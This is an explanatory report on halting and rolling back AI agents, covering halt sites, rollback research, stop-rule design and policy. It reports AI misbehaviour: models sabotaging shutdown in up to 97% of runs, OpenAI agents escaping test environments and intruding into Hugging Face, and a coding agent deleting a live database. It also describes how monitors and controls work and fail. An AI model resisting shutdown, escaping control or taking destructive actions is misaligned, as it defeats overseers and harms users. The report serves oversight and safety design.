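Under EU health and safety law, an employer may not penalise workers for leaving their workplace when they face serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. US safety rules protect some refusals to do work that could kill or seriously injure the worker. These rules might help a warehouse worker whom software sends into the path of a faulty robot. They are less useful to a nurse who thinks an AI system has recommended the wrong dose, because the danger is to the patient.

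Professional rules can fill part of that gap. In Texas, a nurse may refuse to do something that would violate the state's nursing law or the nursing board's rules, as long as the nurse gives that reason at the time, and the employer may not retaliate. The law concerns the act itself, so it should also apply when software recommended the act. A nurse who refused to give a plainly dangerous dose would have a strong case. The case would be much weaker if the software had ranked one patient above another and the nurse merely disagreed, since following the ranking might not break any rule. Even a justified refusal affects only that nurse's patient, so the software could recommend the same dose to the nurse on the next shift.

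## What can still be stopped or undone once an AI agent has acted?

A law can order a company to stop an AI agent or reverse its decisions, but whether anyone can do so depends on how engineers built the agent and the services it uses. People can halt an agent in several places, but each method can leave something running. Other techniques are needed to reverse what the agent has already done, and they can't undo every effect.

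### Six places to halt an agent

The refund agent may depend on equipment owned by several companies. Its language model probably runs on the model developer's servers. The program that turns the model's requests into payments runs somewhere else, perhaps on a server the refund company rents from a cloud provider. Perez identifies six places where someone could stop an agent like this.

| Site | What a halt there achieves | What it can leave running | Who usually controls it |
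|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It produces no new output | Instructions it has already issued | The model's provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The program loses access to a tool | The program, which may retry or find another route | The deployer |
| The program's server | The program stops | The model, and any new copy of the program on another server | The deployer or a cloud operator |
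| The model's servers | The model stops answering requests | The program, with its earlier requests still in progress | The model's provider |
| The chips | The model loses the processors it runs on | Chips outside the control's reach | The chip maker or a regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment switches off | Anything that runs elsewhere | A power company or data centre |

Halting the model doesn't clear the requests it has already made. If two minutes' worth of refunds were waiting, the program would still pay all 80, a total of $4,000. Cutting the program's connection to the payment service would stop those too, so this is a better place to halt the refund agent. But if the program could also issue store credit, it might start giving customers that instead. It might also save the failed requests and resend them once somebody restored the connection.

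Shutting down the program's server would end the retries, unless a cloud service automatically restarted the program on another machine, as some do after a failure. Shutting down the model's servers would also cut off other customers, so the developer would be unlikely to do it over one company's refunds. Even then, the retries might continue, because some programs switch to a second model when the first stops responding.

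Controls on chips and power are even less suited to dealing with one faulty agent. Export controls restrict who can obtain advanced chips, but they don't switch off chips a company already has. Perez cites proposals for chips that would work only while their owner kept renewing a licence. Cutting the power is simpler, but it can damage the logs, which the refund company needs to find its 1,800 wrong refunds.

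None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey names the servers, the chips or the power supply as a place to halt a system, and none provides for a halt at several sites at once. Perez's own list of sites is incomplete. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had been communicating through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Cutting off that channel would have been another way to intervene.

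Telling an agent to stop is less reliable than any of these. In an experiment Perez describes, researchers told thirteen models to allow a shutdown, but some sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The scenarios were artificial, and in more realistic tests the rate of resistance was about 16%. Agents can also obey too easily. One shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Revoking the agent's logins is more reliable, as long as the agent can't restore them.

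### Narrow and broad halts

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also sort kill switches by level, from physical infrastructure up to software and communications. They add that a halt at each level can be narrow or broad. On a network, someone could block one address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, they could disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader halts tend to disrupt more people unconnected to the incident. The organisation that controls the switch may be neither the AI system's developer nor its owner.

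Whoever orders a halt therefore has to work out where the incident is coming from, which halt would end it with the least disruption, who controls that halt and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. This could be hard if an agent had escaped from a test without its operator noticing, and stopping the agent might take several broad halts at once.

The refund company has an easier problem and could work out most of the answers in advance. Revoking the agent's logins for payments and email is the narrowest halt that would end the fault. If the software firm that supplied the agent controls those logins, the manager needs a phone number at the firm that somebody will answer. The manager should check that the halt worked using the payment service's own records, since the agent's log could be missing a payment.

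### Restoring an earlier version or copy

Halting an agent at any of these sites does not undo the effects it has already produced outside its own environment. Perez calls these effects the "blind spot" of stopping.

If a bad update caused the fault, the company could reinstall the previous version of the model or program. As with the CV-screening system, this would not undo the earlier mistakes. It might not fully correct the agent's future behaviour either, because an agent can keep notes from earlier work, and the restored version might read notes the faulty one wrote.

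Correcting only the agent's notes doesn't reverse the changes its earlier actions made, as *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out. If someone then restores the environment to an earlier state, the notes may no longer match it. *AgentRewind* (2026) deals with this by returning the agent's working information and its environment to the same checkpoint, while keeping a separate memory of what it tried before. This is useful for files and programs that the company controls, but it can't return a customer's inbox to its earlier state.

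Restoring the account records from the 10:00 copy would erase valid changes along with the agent's errors. It would be safer to load the copy into a separate database, compare it with the current one and repair only the entries the agent got wrong. To do this, the company would need a log showing which changes the agent made.

### An agent that deleted a live database

Backups can also disappear along with the data. In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the database of an online course platform while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website. He describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

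Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud equipment and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. He had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began building duplicates. Grigorev cancelled the operation, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He asked the agent to remove them, and later gave it the old state file for comparison. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, then ran a command that deletes everything listed in it, including the real course platform with two and a half years of students' work.

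The stop worked, but the clean-up afterwards did the serious damage. Undoing an agent's actions can involve commands just as powerful as the original ones, though people who plan how to halt an agent tend to treat it as the safe part. Grigorev let the agent run the deletion because it looked reasonable, and with the right state file it would have been.

The automatic backups had gone too. Grigorev's cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), confirmed this but then found a snapshot that he couldn't see. AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev used it to recreate the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, and rebuilt the rest of the platform with Terraform. The nightly backup ran at 2 a.m. and the deletion happened at about 11 p.m., so the snapshot may have missed a day's submissions, though he doesn't report losing any.

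Fortune (2026) traced the incident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage and made backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. Every night an automated process builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. That test matters because, until the deletion, he had assumed his backups would work and had never fully tested restoring one.

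### Making several steps take effect together

A transaction groups several steps so that either all of them take effect or none does. Databases have long used transactions, and researchers are now trying to extend them to AI agents. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that prepares an agent's external actions, checks them as a group, and only then releases or abandons them. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a similar unit of work, whose effects become permanent only if they meet the task's conditions. Otherwise the software rolls them back or compensates for them.

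A transaction could combine the refund agent's payment, account update and email, so that the customer wouldn't get an email about the refund if the payment failed. Transactions prevent half-finished work, but the agent's wrong refunds were all complete. Each one would have gone through as a successful transaction unless the final check compared it with other information, such as the record of returned goods.

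### Cancelling actions one by one

After an action has taken effect, software can look for another action that cancels it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". One way to support this is to keep a list of everything the agent does. *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system, STRATUS, in which a separate undo agent keeps such a list and uses it to reverse actions.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, used ordinary software to undo an agent's actions. Their system logs each action and, if it can't get past a failure, runs the cancelling actions in reverse order. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the researchers rigged the third booking to fail, so the agent needed to cancel the first two. RAC left no unwanted bookings in two of three runs. SagaLLM, a rival system that plans its cancelling actions in advance, managed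 this in one of three, and ordinary agents in none. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the Gemini 2.5 Flash used earlier, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but the results suggest that undoing even two bookings was unreliable.

RAC also has a risky default. If it can't find a cancelling action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Sending an email has no cancelling action, so RAC could report a successful rollback of the refund agent's work while 1,800 customers still had the wrong message. It would be safer for the software to list actions it can't cancel for a person to deal with.

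*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that actions used to cancel earlier ones also need their own permissions. It explains why an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. A payment service might pay a customer and then lose its connection before confirming the payment. If the agent tries again, the customer could be paid twice.

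*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents recover when the confirmation of an action is missing. It ran each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once without the confirmation, to separate agents that couldn't do the task from those that couldn't recover. The main study had 2,880 of these pairs across 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. Agents completed the task in 83.54% of the normal runs. In the pairs where they did, they recovered from the missing confirmation only 46.72% of the time. When agents simply retried, they duplicated an action in 53.33% of trials.

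The main study used small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers found the same gap with commercial models. A better remedy was to attach a unique key to each request so that the receiving service could recognise a repeat. Only three of the 12 tasks used services that supported this. On those three, agents always recovered and never duplicated an action, but across all 12 the keys reduced duplicates only to 45.42%. The refund company therefore needs a payment service that checks the keys.

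### Holding an action before it takes effect

It is best to stop irreversible actions, such as sending an email, before they happen. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sorts an agent's actions by whether it can undo or postpone them. It lets reversible actions, such as hotel bookings, go ahead immediately and cancels them if the larger task fails. It saves up changes that can wait, such as edits to local files, and holds irreversible actions until the whole task is ready to complete.

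The researchers tested this by trying each method on 500 emails that an agent should never have sent, because the task behind each email had failed or been cancelled.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Cancelling actions after a failure | 400 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and repeating steps | 200 |
| Atomix, holding emails until the task is complete | 0 |
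| Atomix, with emails wrongly labelled as reversible or harmless | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails it should have sent, so Atomix didn't succeed just by blocking everything. Two other methods that held emails back also sent no wrong ones. The last row shows how much the results depend on someone labelling each action correctly.

Holding actions back made less difference to whether an agent could finish its work cleanly. Mohammadi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 30 simulated customer service tasks and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing, which is far harsher than normal use. The agent completed 57% of the tasks cleanly with Atomix and 53% with the checkpoint method, a difference of one task. With the six other methods, it completed between 0% and 7%. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together, because the first may already have happened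 when the second fails.

Atomix releases an action when the software's conditions are met, and those conditions don't have to include a person's approval. A company could require approval, and would probably want to for large payments. Koch and Wellbrock's proposed timing question also covers whether intervening would defeat the task. Holding a $5,000 refund for an hour probably wouldn't, but a fraud alert would fail its purpose if it were held until someone came back from lunch.

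A delay can also help when nobody checks the agent's action in advance. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, a company whose software serves car rental businesses. Railway, its cloud provider, said the agent had an access token with the widest possible permissions. Railway had offsite backups, but the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable. The data was later restored, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), and Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions like this one, which used to take effect immediately. As with Grigorev's database, the recovery seems to have depended on the cloud provider having a copy that the customer couldn't see.

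### The refund agent at 10:55

When the manager halts the refund agent at 10:55, 600 of its 1,800 wrong refunds ($30,000) are already final, and another 40 become final every minute. The table shows how much the company would save by cancelling all the remaining refunds together, depending on when it cancels them.

| Time of cancellation | Refunds already final | Refunds cancelled | Money saved |
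|---|---|---|---|
| 10:55 | 600 | 1,200 | $60,000 |
| 11:00 | 800 | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| 11:10 | 1,200 | 600 | $30,000 |
| 11:25 | 1,800 | 0 | $0 |

If the company has no tool for bulk cancellation, the order of cancellation matters too. Suppose ten clerks can each cancel two refunds a minute, or 20 in total. If they always pick the refunds closest to becoming final, they can keep going until 11:25 and cancel 600. If they start with the newest, they have none left to cancel by 11:15 and have stopped only 400, because the older ones have become final in the meantime. RAC cancels in reverse order because later actions often depend on earlier ones. These refunds don't depend on each other, so reverse order has no such benefit here and would cost the company another $10,000.

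The company has to know which refunds it managed to cancel before it sends the emails. It needs to tell customers whose refunds were cancelled that no money is coming, and ask customers whose refunds are final to return the money. If it writes to everyone at 10:55, before it knows this, some of the corrections will be wrong.

The account records are less urgent, except for the backup. The next hourly copy, at 11:00, will contain the agent's wrong entries. If the company keeps only the latest copy, it has five minutes to save the clean one from 10:00.

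A built-in delay would have helped more than any of this. If the company had held each email for 30 minutes, until its refund became final, only 600 wrong emails would have gone out by 10:55. If it had held both refunds and emails for an hour, no wrong refunds or emails would have gone out by then. The 1,800 wrong refunds would still be in a queue, behind 600 correct ones from before the fault. But the manager would have to halt the queue as well as the model, or the program would start paying the wrong refunds at 11:10.

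## What does specifying a stop add to being able to stop?

A working stop control that anyone nearby is free to use can still go unused until it is too late. Perez gives an example from February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Any rider could have pressed the button without permission, but no particular rider was responsible for doing so.

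A company with an AI agent can end up in the same position. The manager knows how to halt the agent and the clerks have all noticed something odd, but each assumes somebody else is dealing with it.

### Ability, authority, specification and proof

A company needs four things before it can rely on a stop. The table illustrates them with the refund agent and the check suggested earlier, in which the company compares 20 refunds every five minutes with its record of returned products.

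| What the company needs | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical ability | A control exists that halts the system | Revoking the agent's logins for payments and email |
| Authority | Somebody has permission to use the control | The shift supervisor may halt the agent without asking a director |
| Specification | A written rule sets the trigger, the person, the time limit, the scope and the conditions for restarting | "If more than two refunds in a check fail, the shift supervisor halts payments and emails within five minutes of the alert. The finance manager may restart the agent after 100 test refunds with no errors" |
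| Proof | Records show that the control and the people worked | A log of last month's timed drill |

A specification settles when the supervisor must use their authority to halt the agent. This matters most when the evidence is unclear, because a supervisor who halts a healthy agent will have to explain why customers weren't paid, while one who waits can always say they were still checking. Without a specification, the supervisor has to weigh this up while the agent pays out $2,000 a minute. With a written trigger, most of the argument happens beforehand, and it is harder to blame the supervisor for a halt that turns out to be unnecessary.

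Perez points out that pressing an escalator's stop button for no reason can injure riders, so a stop can fail by being too easy to use as well as by going unused. A badly chosen trigger would make a company repeatedly halt an agent that is working properly, and staff would probably learn to ignore the trigger.

The scope of a written rule also has to match what the control can do. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026, mentioned earlier, affected all its users because the US government had ordered the company to keep foreign nationals away from the models, and the company couldn't sort its users by nationality. The refund company would have the same problem if its policy required the supervisor to halt only refunds above $100 but the payment service offered a single login for all refunds.

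The June case also gives an example of a condition for restarting. The government had pointed to a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked this method, and access returned in stages, the last on 1 July.

Proof is separate from the other three because a written rule can be inaccurate. The supervisor may have left the company, or the login page may have moved. A drill would catch either problem. But a drill in which a manager says "now" and a clerk revokes the login tests only the control, not whether anybody would have decided to halt the agent at three in the morning.

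### How fast a stop has to be

A stop comes early enough to keep every effect reversible only if:

*time to detect + time to decide + time to halt < time to the point of no return*

The three times on the left are consecutive. Their total and the time to the point of no return are both measured from when the first faulty action takes effect.

Suppose the company detects the refund fault after 12 minutes, at 10:22. The supervisor takes 20 minutes to decide what to do, and revoking the logins takes one more. That makes 33 minutes, but a refund becomes final after 30, so the 120 refunds from the first three minutes of the fault, worth $6,000, are already final.

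The next table shows what the company would gain by improving one of the three times and leaving the others alone.

| Change | Detect + decide + halt, in minutes | Wrong refunds issued | Already final at the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 + 20 + 1 = 33 | 1,320 | 120 |
| The control works instantly | 12 + 20 + 0 = 32 | 1,280 | 80 |
| The check finds the fault in 5 minutes | 5 + 20 + 1 = 26 | 1,040 | 0 |
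| The supervisor must decide within 5 minutes | 12 + 5 + 1 = 18 | 720 | 0 |

Even a perfect off switch would miss the limit here, because deciding to use it takes too long. The company would do far better to spend its effort on the decision, which a written trigger and time limit can shorten.

When the rule's time limit starts determines whether it covers the decision to stop or only the halt itself. Under "Halt the agent within five minutes of the decision to stop", a supervisor could think for two hours and still comply. "Halt the agent within five minutes of the alert" also limits the time spent deciding.

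An average decision time can also hide the problem. If the supervisor decides in five minutes nine times out of ten but takes an hour the tenth time because they are on a flight, the average is ten and a half minutes, and the company would seem to have time to spare. But on the tenth occasion it would take 73 minutes to halt the agent, and by then 1,720 refunds would be final. Meeting a time limit therefore requires a deputy who can act when the supervisor doesn't answer.

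With a five-minute limit on the decision, the company halts the agent at 10:28 and has 12 minutes to cancel the earliest refunds before they become final. No stop can meet the condition for the emails, so stopping the agent can only limit how many go out. A late stop is still worth making, because halting the agent after 33 minutes prevents every refund it would have issued in the 34th minute.

### The stop that didn't fire at OpenAI

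An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 is unusually well documented for this purpose, because the company published the times. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, summarises the company's report. On 20 September an AI agent in a training run reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. What happened next was roughly this:

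1. About 12 minutes after the agent first got a query through to an outside service, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert.
2. Three minutes later, a member of staff acknowledged the alert.
3. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't.
4. About two and a half hours after the alert, staff stopped it by hand.

The run continued for about 162 minutes after the first successful query. Detection took 12 of those minutes, and about 147 passed after a person at OpenAI acknowledged the alert.

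The detection was an improvement on July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed and stopped them, and Perez reports that OpenAI took another four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. OpenAI had since expanded its monitoring, but detecting the problem within minutes was of limited use because stopping it took hours.

OpenAI also had a written rule for this kind of situation, published a month earlier in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If monitoring found a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system would page the safety, security and research teams. If they couldn't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were "expected to pause the activity".

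This specification is fairly good because it has a trigger and a time limit, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, so uncertainty leads to a pause. The rule applied to training runs that gave tools to models at or above a certain capability level. If it covered this run and the alert had the highest priority, the teams should have paused the run within 42 minutes of the first query, and they were two hours late.

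The rule had weak points, though. It gave the job to three teams rather than one person, which is close to the situation on the escalator. Its wording, "expected to", is also weaker than "must". A staff member who believed the run would stop automatically might reasonably have thought there was nothing left to decide.

Of the four things in the earlier table, OpenAI clearly had the technical ability, since staff stopped the run by hand, and presumably they had the authority. It had at least part of a specification. It lacked proof that the automatic stop worked. A test that sent a false alert through every step, from the monitor to halting the run, might have revealed that the last step didn't work, unless the fault was specific to this run.

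One incident can't show how much a written rule helps. Without the August rule, staff might have taken even longer, or just as long. But the incident is good evidence that a written rule isn't enough, even at a company that had a strong reason to get this right so soon after the Hugging Face intrusion.

### What OpenAI specified afterwards

When OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, it set a written test for ending the pause, which most stop rules in AI laws lack. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI would restart only after it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and carried out more red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break its own controls). The pause lasted until 1 October, and OpenAI announced that it would never resume training the model involved.

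On 28 September OpenAI published early guidelines on safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines these as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI wants such documentation before anyone continues a training run of its most advanced models, though it says it is still working towards full safety cases.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the guidelines in more detail. Several of them concern who can stop a run and when:

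- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
- The senior leaders who review a safety case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run alone.
- Somebody outside the case's authorship writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to answer.
- If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, such as a newly found security flaw, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect at once.

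The individual veto speeds up the decision, because nobody has to wait for the others to agree. It also makes a halt more likely when reviewers disagree. If three reviewers each have a 70% chance of spotting a serious problem and judge independently, the chance of a halt is about 97% when one veto is enough and about 34% when all three have to agree. The individual veto also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound runs, single vetoes would hold up about 14% of them. Real reviewers read the same safety case and tend to miss the same things, so the true benefit is smaller.

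On 20 September a member of staff acknowledged the alert within three minutes. If acknowledging an alert means only confirming that somebody has seen it, the rule on unacknowledged alerts wouldn't have stopped that run. Like the August rule, a safer version would pause the run unless somebody showed that the alert was false, and it would do so automatically.

By November OpenAI had moved in that direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes its safeguards from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, the system now automatically stops the work and pages security staff at the same time if monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet.

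The halt goes through a new central system, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes as a way to track every research job that runs a model and to halt the model's output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if somebody has marked the job as terminated. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

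The stop takes effect where the model runs, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the job's program didn't include a stop function. Control Room is also designed to fail closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses requests from every job Control Room covers, including all research jobs on OpenAI's most advanced models, until Control Room is working again.

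| Part of the rule | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A likely violation of a critical security boundary | Monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet |
| Who stops the work | The safety, security and research teams | The system, automatically |
| Time limit | 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false | 35 seconds from the decision to stop |
| What stops | "The activity" | The job's model output |
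| If the stop mechanism breaks | Nothing specified | Model output stops |

The 35 seconds are only the last of the three times in the timing condition. On 20 September, a 35-second halt would have made little difference if staff had still taken two and a half hours to order it. Making the decision automatic saves more time. With the same 12-minute alert and an automatic trigger, the run would have lost its model after about 13 minutes instead of 162.

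Control Room stops the model's output, but a program could still carry out instructions that the model issued before the halt, as with the refund agent. Failing closed suits research jobs because no customer depends on them. A hospital would need to think much harder before letting a broken control system shut off everything connected to it.

The refund company couldn't use Control Room, which covers OpenAI's own research. But if its agent ran on an OpenAI model, a related mechanism might apply. OpenAI's *misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains how OpenAI can block a request when its monitoring finds a problem. The guide warns that setting up an automatic alert "does not enable automatic stopping". A company could easily assume that it does, and wait after an alert for a stop that nobody had enabled.

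The guide also covers what a developer should do after OpenAI blocks a request. The company's program should send no further actions for that conversation and shouldn't automatically retry. It should keep the relevant records and show the error to the person responsible for the task, who then compares what the agent did with what it was meant to do. The deployer is responsible for this part of the stop. If the refund company's program ignored the error and switched to another supplier's model, OpenAI's block would not stop the agent.

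### Whether people notice that they should act

Automatic triggers work when software can recognise the problem. Many rules instead rely on an overseer to notice that an output is wrong, and researchers have long doubted that people do this well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies might even do harm by making it seem acceptable to use a faulty algorithm because a person was watching it. Green proposed that an agency should have to produce evidence that its planned oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

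Green wrote before AI agents became widespread, but experiments from 2025 suggest the same conclusion. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job applicants for 16 occupations. Some participants saw recommendations from simulated AI systems that favoured applicants of a particular race. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no race, participants chose applicants of each race at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they favoured the same race as the system up to 90% of the time. Some participants followed the bias even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

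This resembles the CV-screening case, where recruiters could override any score. The participants were just as free to disagree with the system, but that freedom did little for the applicants when the person who had it saw no reason to use it.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small, but an effect that large would matter a great deal in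 a hospital.

The effort of intervening also seems to affect whether people do it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggestions from an AI system. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A company that makes its supervisor fill in a long form after every halt should therefore probably expect fewer halts, even when they are needed. The study also found that participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it.

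These experiments tested refusal and override of single outputs, mostly in artificial conditions. No participant had a stop button or a written rule about when to intervene, so the results don't show that a written trigger would have helped. The results are still a reason to be wary of triggers that depend on the supervisor noticing a problem. A rule such as "the supervisor shall halt the agent on noticing a serious error" adds a duty to act, but how soon the error is detected still depends on the skill that failed in these studies. A trigger based on a count, such as three failed refunds out of 20, doesn't rely on the supervisor's suspicion, but somebody must still choose the right thing to count.

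### How often harmful AI systems go unstopped

Perez began with about 1,400 reports of past harm involving AI and had two language models from different companies code each one separately, under a protocol he had fixed in advance. The analysis kept 1,213 incidents. In 972 of them, about 80%, the coding found no stop.

| What the coding found | Incidents | Share of 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| Some kind of stop | 241 | 20% |
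| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was possible but absent, and authority was missing | 506 | 42% |
| A stop was possible but absent, and technology was missing | 126 | 10% |

Across all the incidents, missing authority was four times as common as missing technology. This supports Perez's argument that a stop is an institution as well as a switch. In most of these cases, somebody had built the switch or could have, but nobody with the right to use it was able to.

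However, the overall figures are a poor guide to the refund agent, because the pattern reversed for agentic systems and for physical harm, where the missing element was mostly technical. This makes sense because a company usually has the right to halt its own agent but may have no single control that reaches every service the agent uses, and a better policy won't supply one.

The 340 incidents with an unused stop are the most relevant to specification, because the ability and authority to stop were apparently both present. The stop may have gone unused because nobody noticed the harm, because several people noticed and each left it to the others, or because the person in charge decided to carry on. A written rule would help most where people left it to each other. It might also help where the person in charge decided to carry on, if it took away that choice. It wouldn't help where nobody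 noticed the harm unless it also required better monitoring. The total doesn't show how common each reason was, so 340 is better read as an upper limit on the incidents where a clearer rule alone might have been enough.

All these numbers warrant caution. When somebody halts a system before it does any damage, the case is seldom reported as a harm, so a collection of harms tends to miss the most successful stops. The 80% therefore probably overstates how often people fail to stop a misbehaving system. The coding also required judging whether a stop would have been possible, and news reports rarely contain enough about a company's internal controls to settle that. Using two language models helps to catch careless errors, but it helps less if both apply the same wrong definition of a stop.

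Deepfakes, which are fake recordings or images of real people, are particularly hard to classify. By the time a deepfake harms someone, the AI system that made it has usually finished, and only a file on a website remains. If a coder counts removing the file as a stop, the technology clearly exists, but the victim lacks the authority to make the website act. If only interrupting the AI system counts, there may have been nothing left to stop. Counting removal would put many deepfakes in the "authority was missing" row without showing whether companies can halt their own systems.

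To measure what a written rule adds, researchers would need to compare similar organisations with and without one. Neither Perez's study nor the experiments on overseers make this comparison. Even that comparison could mislead, because a company that writes careful stop rules probably also monitors its systems more closely, and may report more incidents simply because it finds more.

A company could run a rough test of this with its own staff. The refund company, for example, could give half of its shift supervisors the written trigger and the other half only general permission to halt the agent, then feed the same fault into a test copy of the agent on each shift. Detection takes 12 minutes and the halt takes one, so a supervisor has less than 17 minutes to decide before the first refund becomes final. The company could count how many supervisors in each group halted the agent in time.

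## When is a general duty enough, and when is an explicit requirement needed?

A written stop rule may be useful to one company, but that doesn't mean a law or standard should require one from every company. A framework could keep its general duty to manage risk and let each organisation decide whether it needs such a rule.

### The case for general duties

AI systems differ so much that a single rule about stopping would suit few of them. The refund agent needs a fast cut-off. A tool that drafts letters for staff may not, because staff can leave a bad draft unsent. A system that controls an infusion pump needs a way to hand over control while the drug keeps flowing. A general duty covers all three, and systems that nobody has built yet. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications firms, argues that governments should define the safety outcomes they want and leave the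 methods to industry. It compares this to aviation's move towards performance-based rules.

Many companies also have procedures for responding to incidents and approving software changes. If the refund company already has a manager on call for payment failures, a separate AI procedure could alert a different manager, and each might assume the other was handling the fault. CCIA wants new laws only where somebody has shown a gap in the existing ones.

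Explicit rules can also encourage box-ticking. A company could satisfy "the system shall have a stop button" with a button that halts the model but leaves 80 payments in a queue. Under a general duty, an auditor could at least ask whether the button reduces the risk.

Detailed rules can become outdated too. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, point out that lawmakers began drafting the EU AI Act before the most prominent developments in generative AI. They think rules that set broad outcomes and general processes may last longer, and that voluntary standards suit specific problems because they are easier to update than laws. But they recommend a mix, with detailed requirements for well-understood risks.

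### What NIST asked about undoing an agent's actions

In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026), NIST asked how far people already use "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" for an agent's unwanted actions (question 4(b)). NIST included this among nine questions that respondents with little time should answer first. But the question is about current practice, so it doesn't show that NIST plans to require the power to roll back. None of the questions mentions stopping or shutting down an agent.

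NIST's request for information on AI agent security drew more than 930 comments, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed the more than 80 they considered substantive. They found that the most common position, taken by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was to extend existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. Two US banking associations asked for voluntary, technology-neutral guidance, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026). Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, report wide agreement that established security practices still apply but need adapting for agents.

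Extending a framework can also make it more specific. For example, NIST could add a control to its existing catalogue that explicitly requires a way to halt an agent. Wallsten and Oh Lam list monitoring with rollback among the most repeated requests. Even CCIA wants people to have "clear authority to stop or modify operations", along with reversible controls and logs detailed enough to allow rollback. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether a framework should explicitly require these powers than about whether somebody should have them.

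Relying on existing incident procedures also has a weakness. In their filings, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that current federal definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The refund agent used its own login and did nothing its permissions forbade, so if the company's incident plan starts only when someone gains unauthorised access, the agent's actions would not have triggered it.

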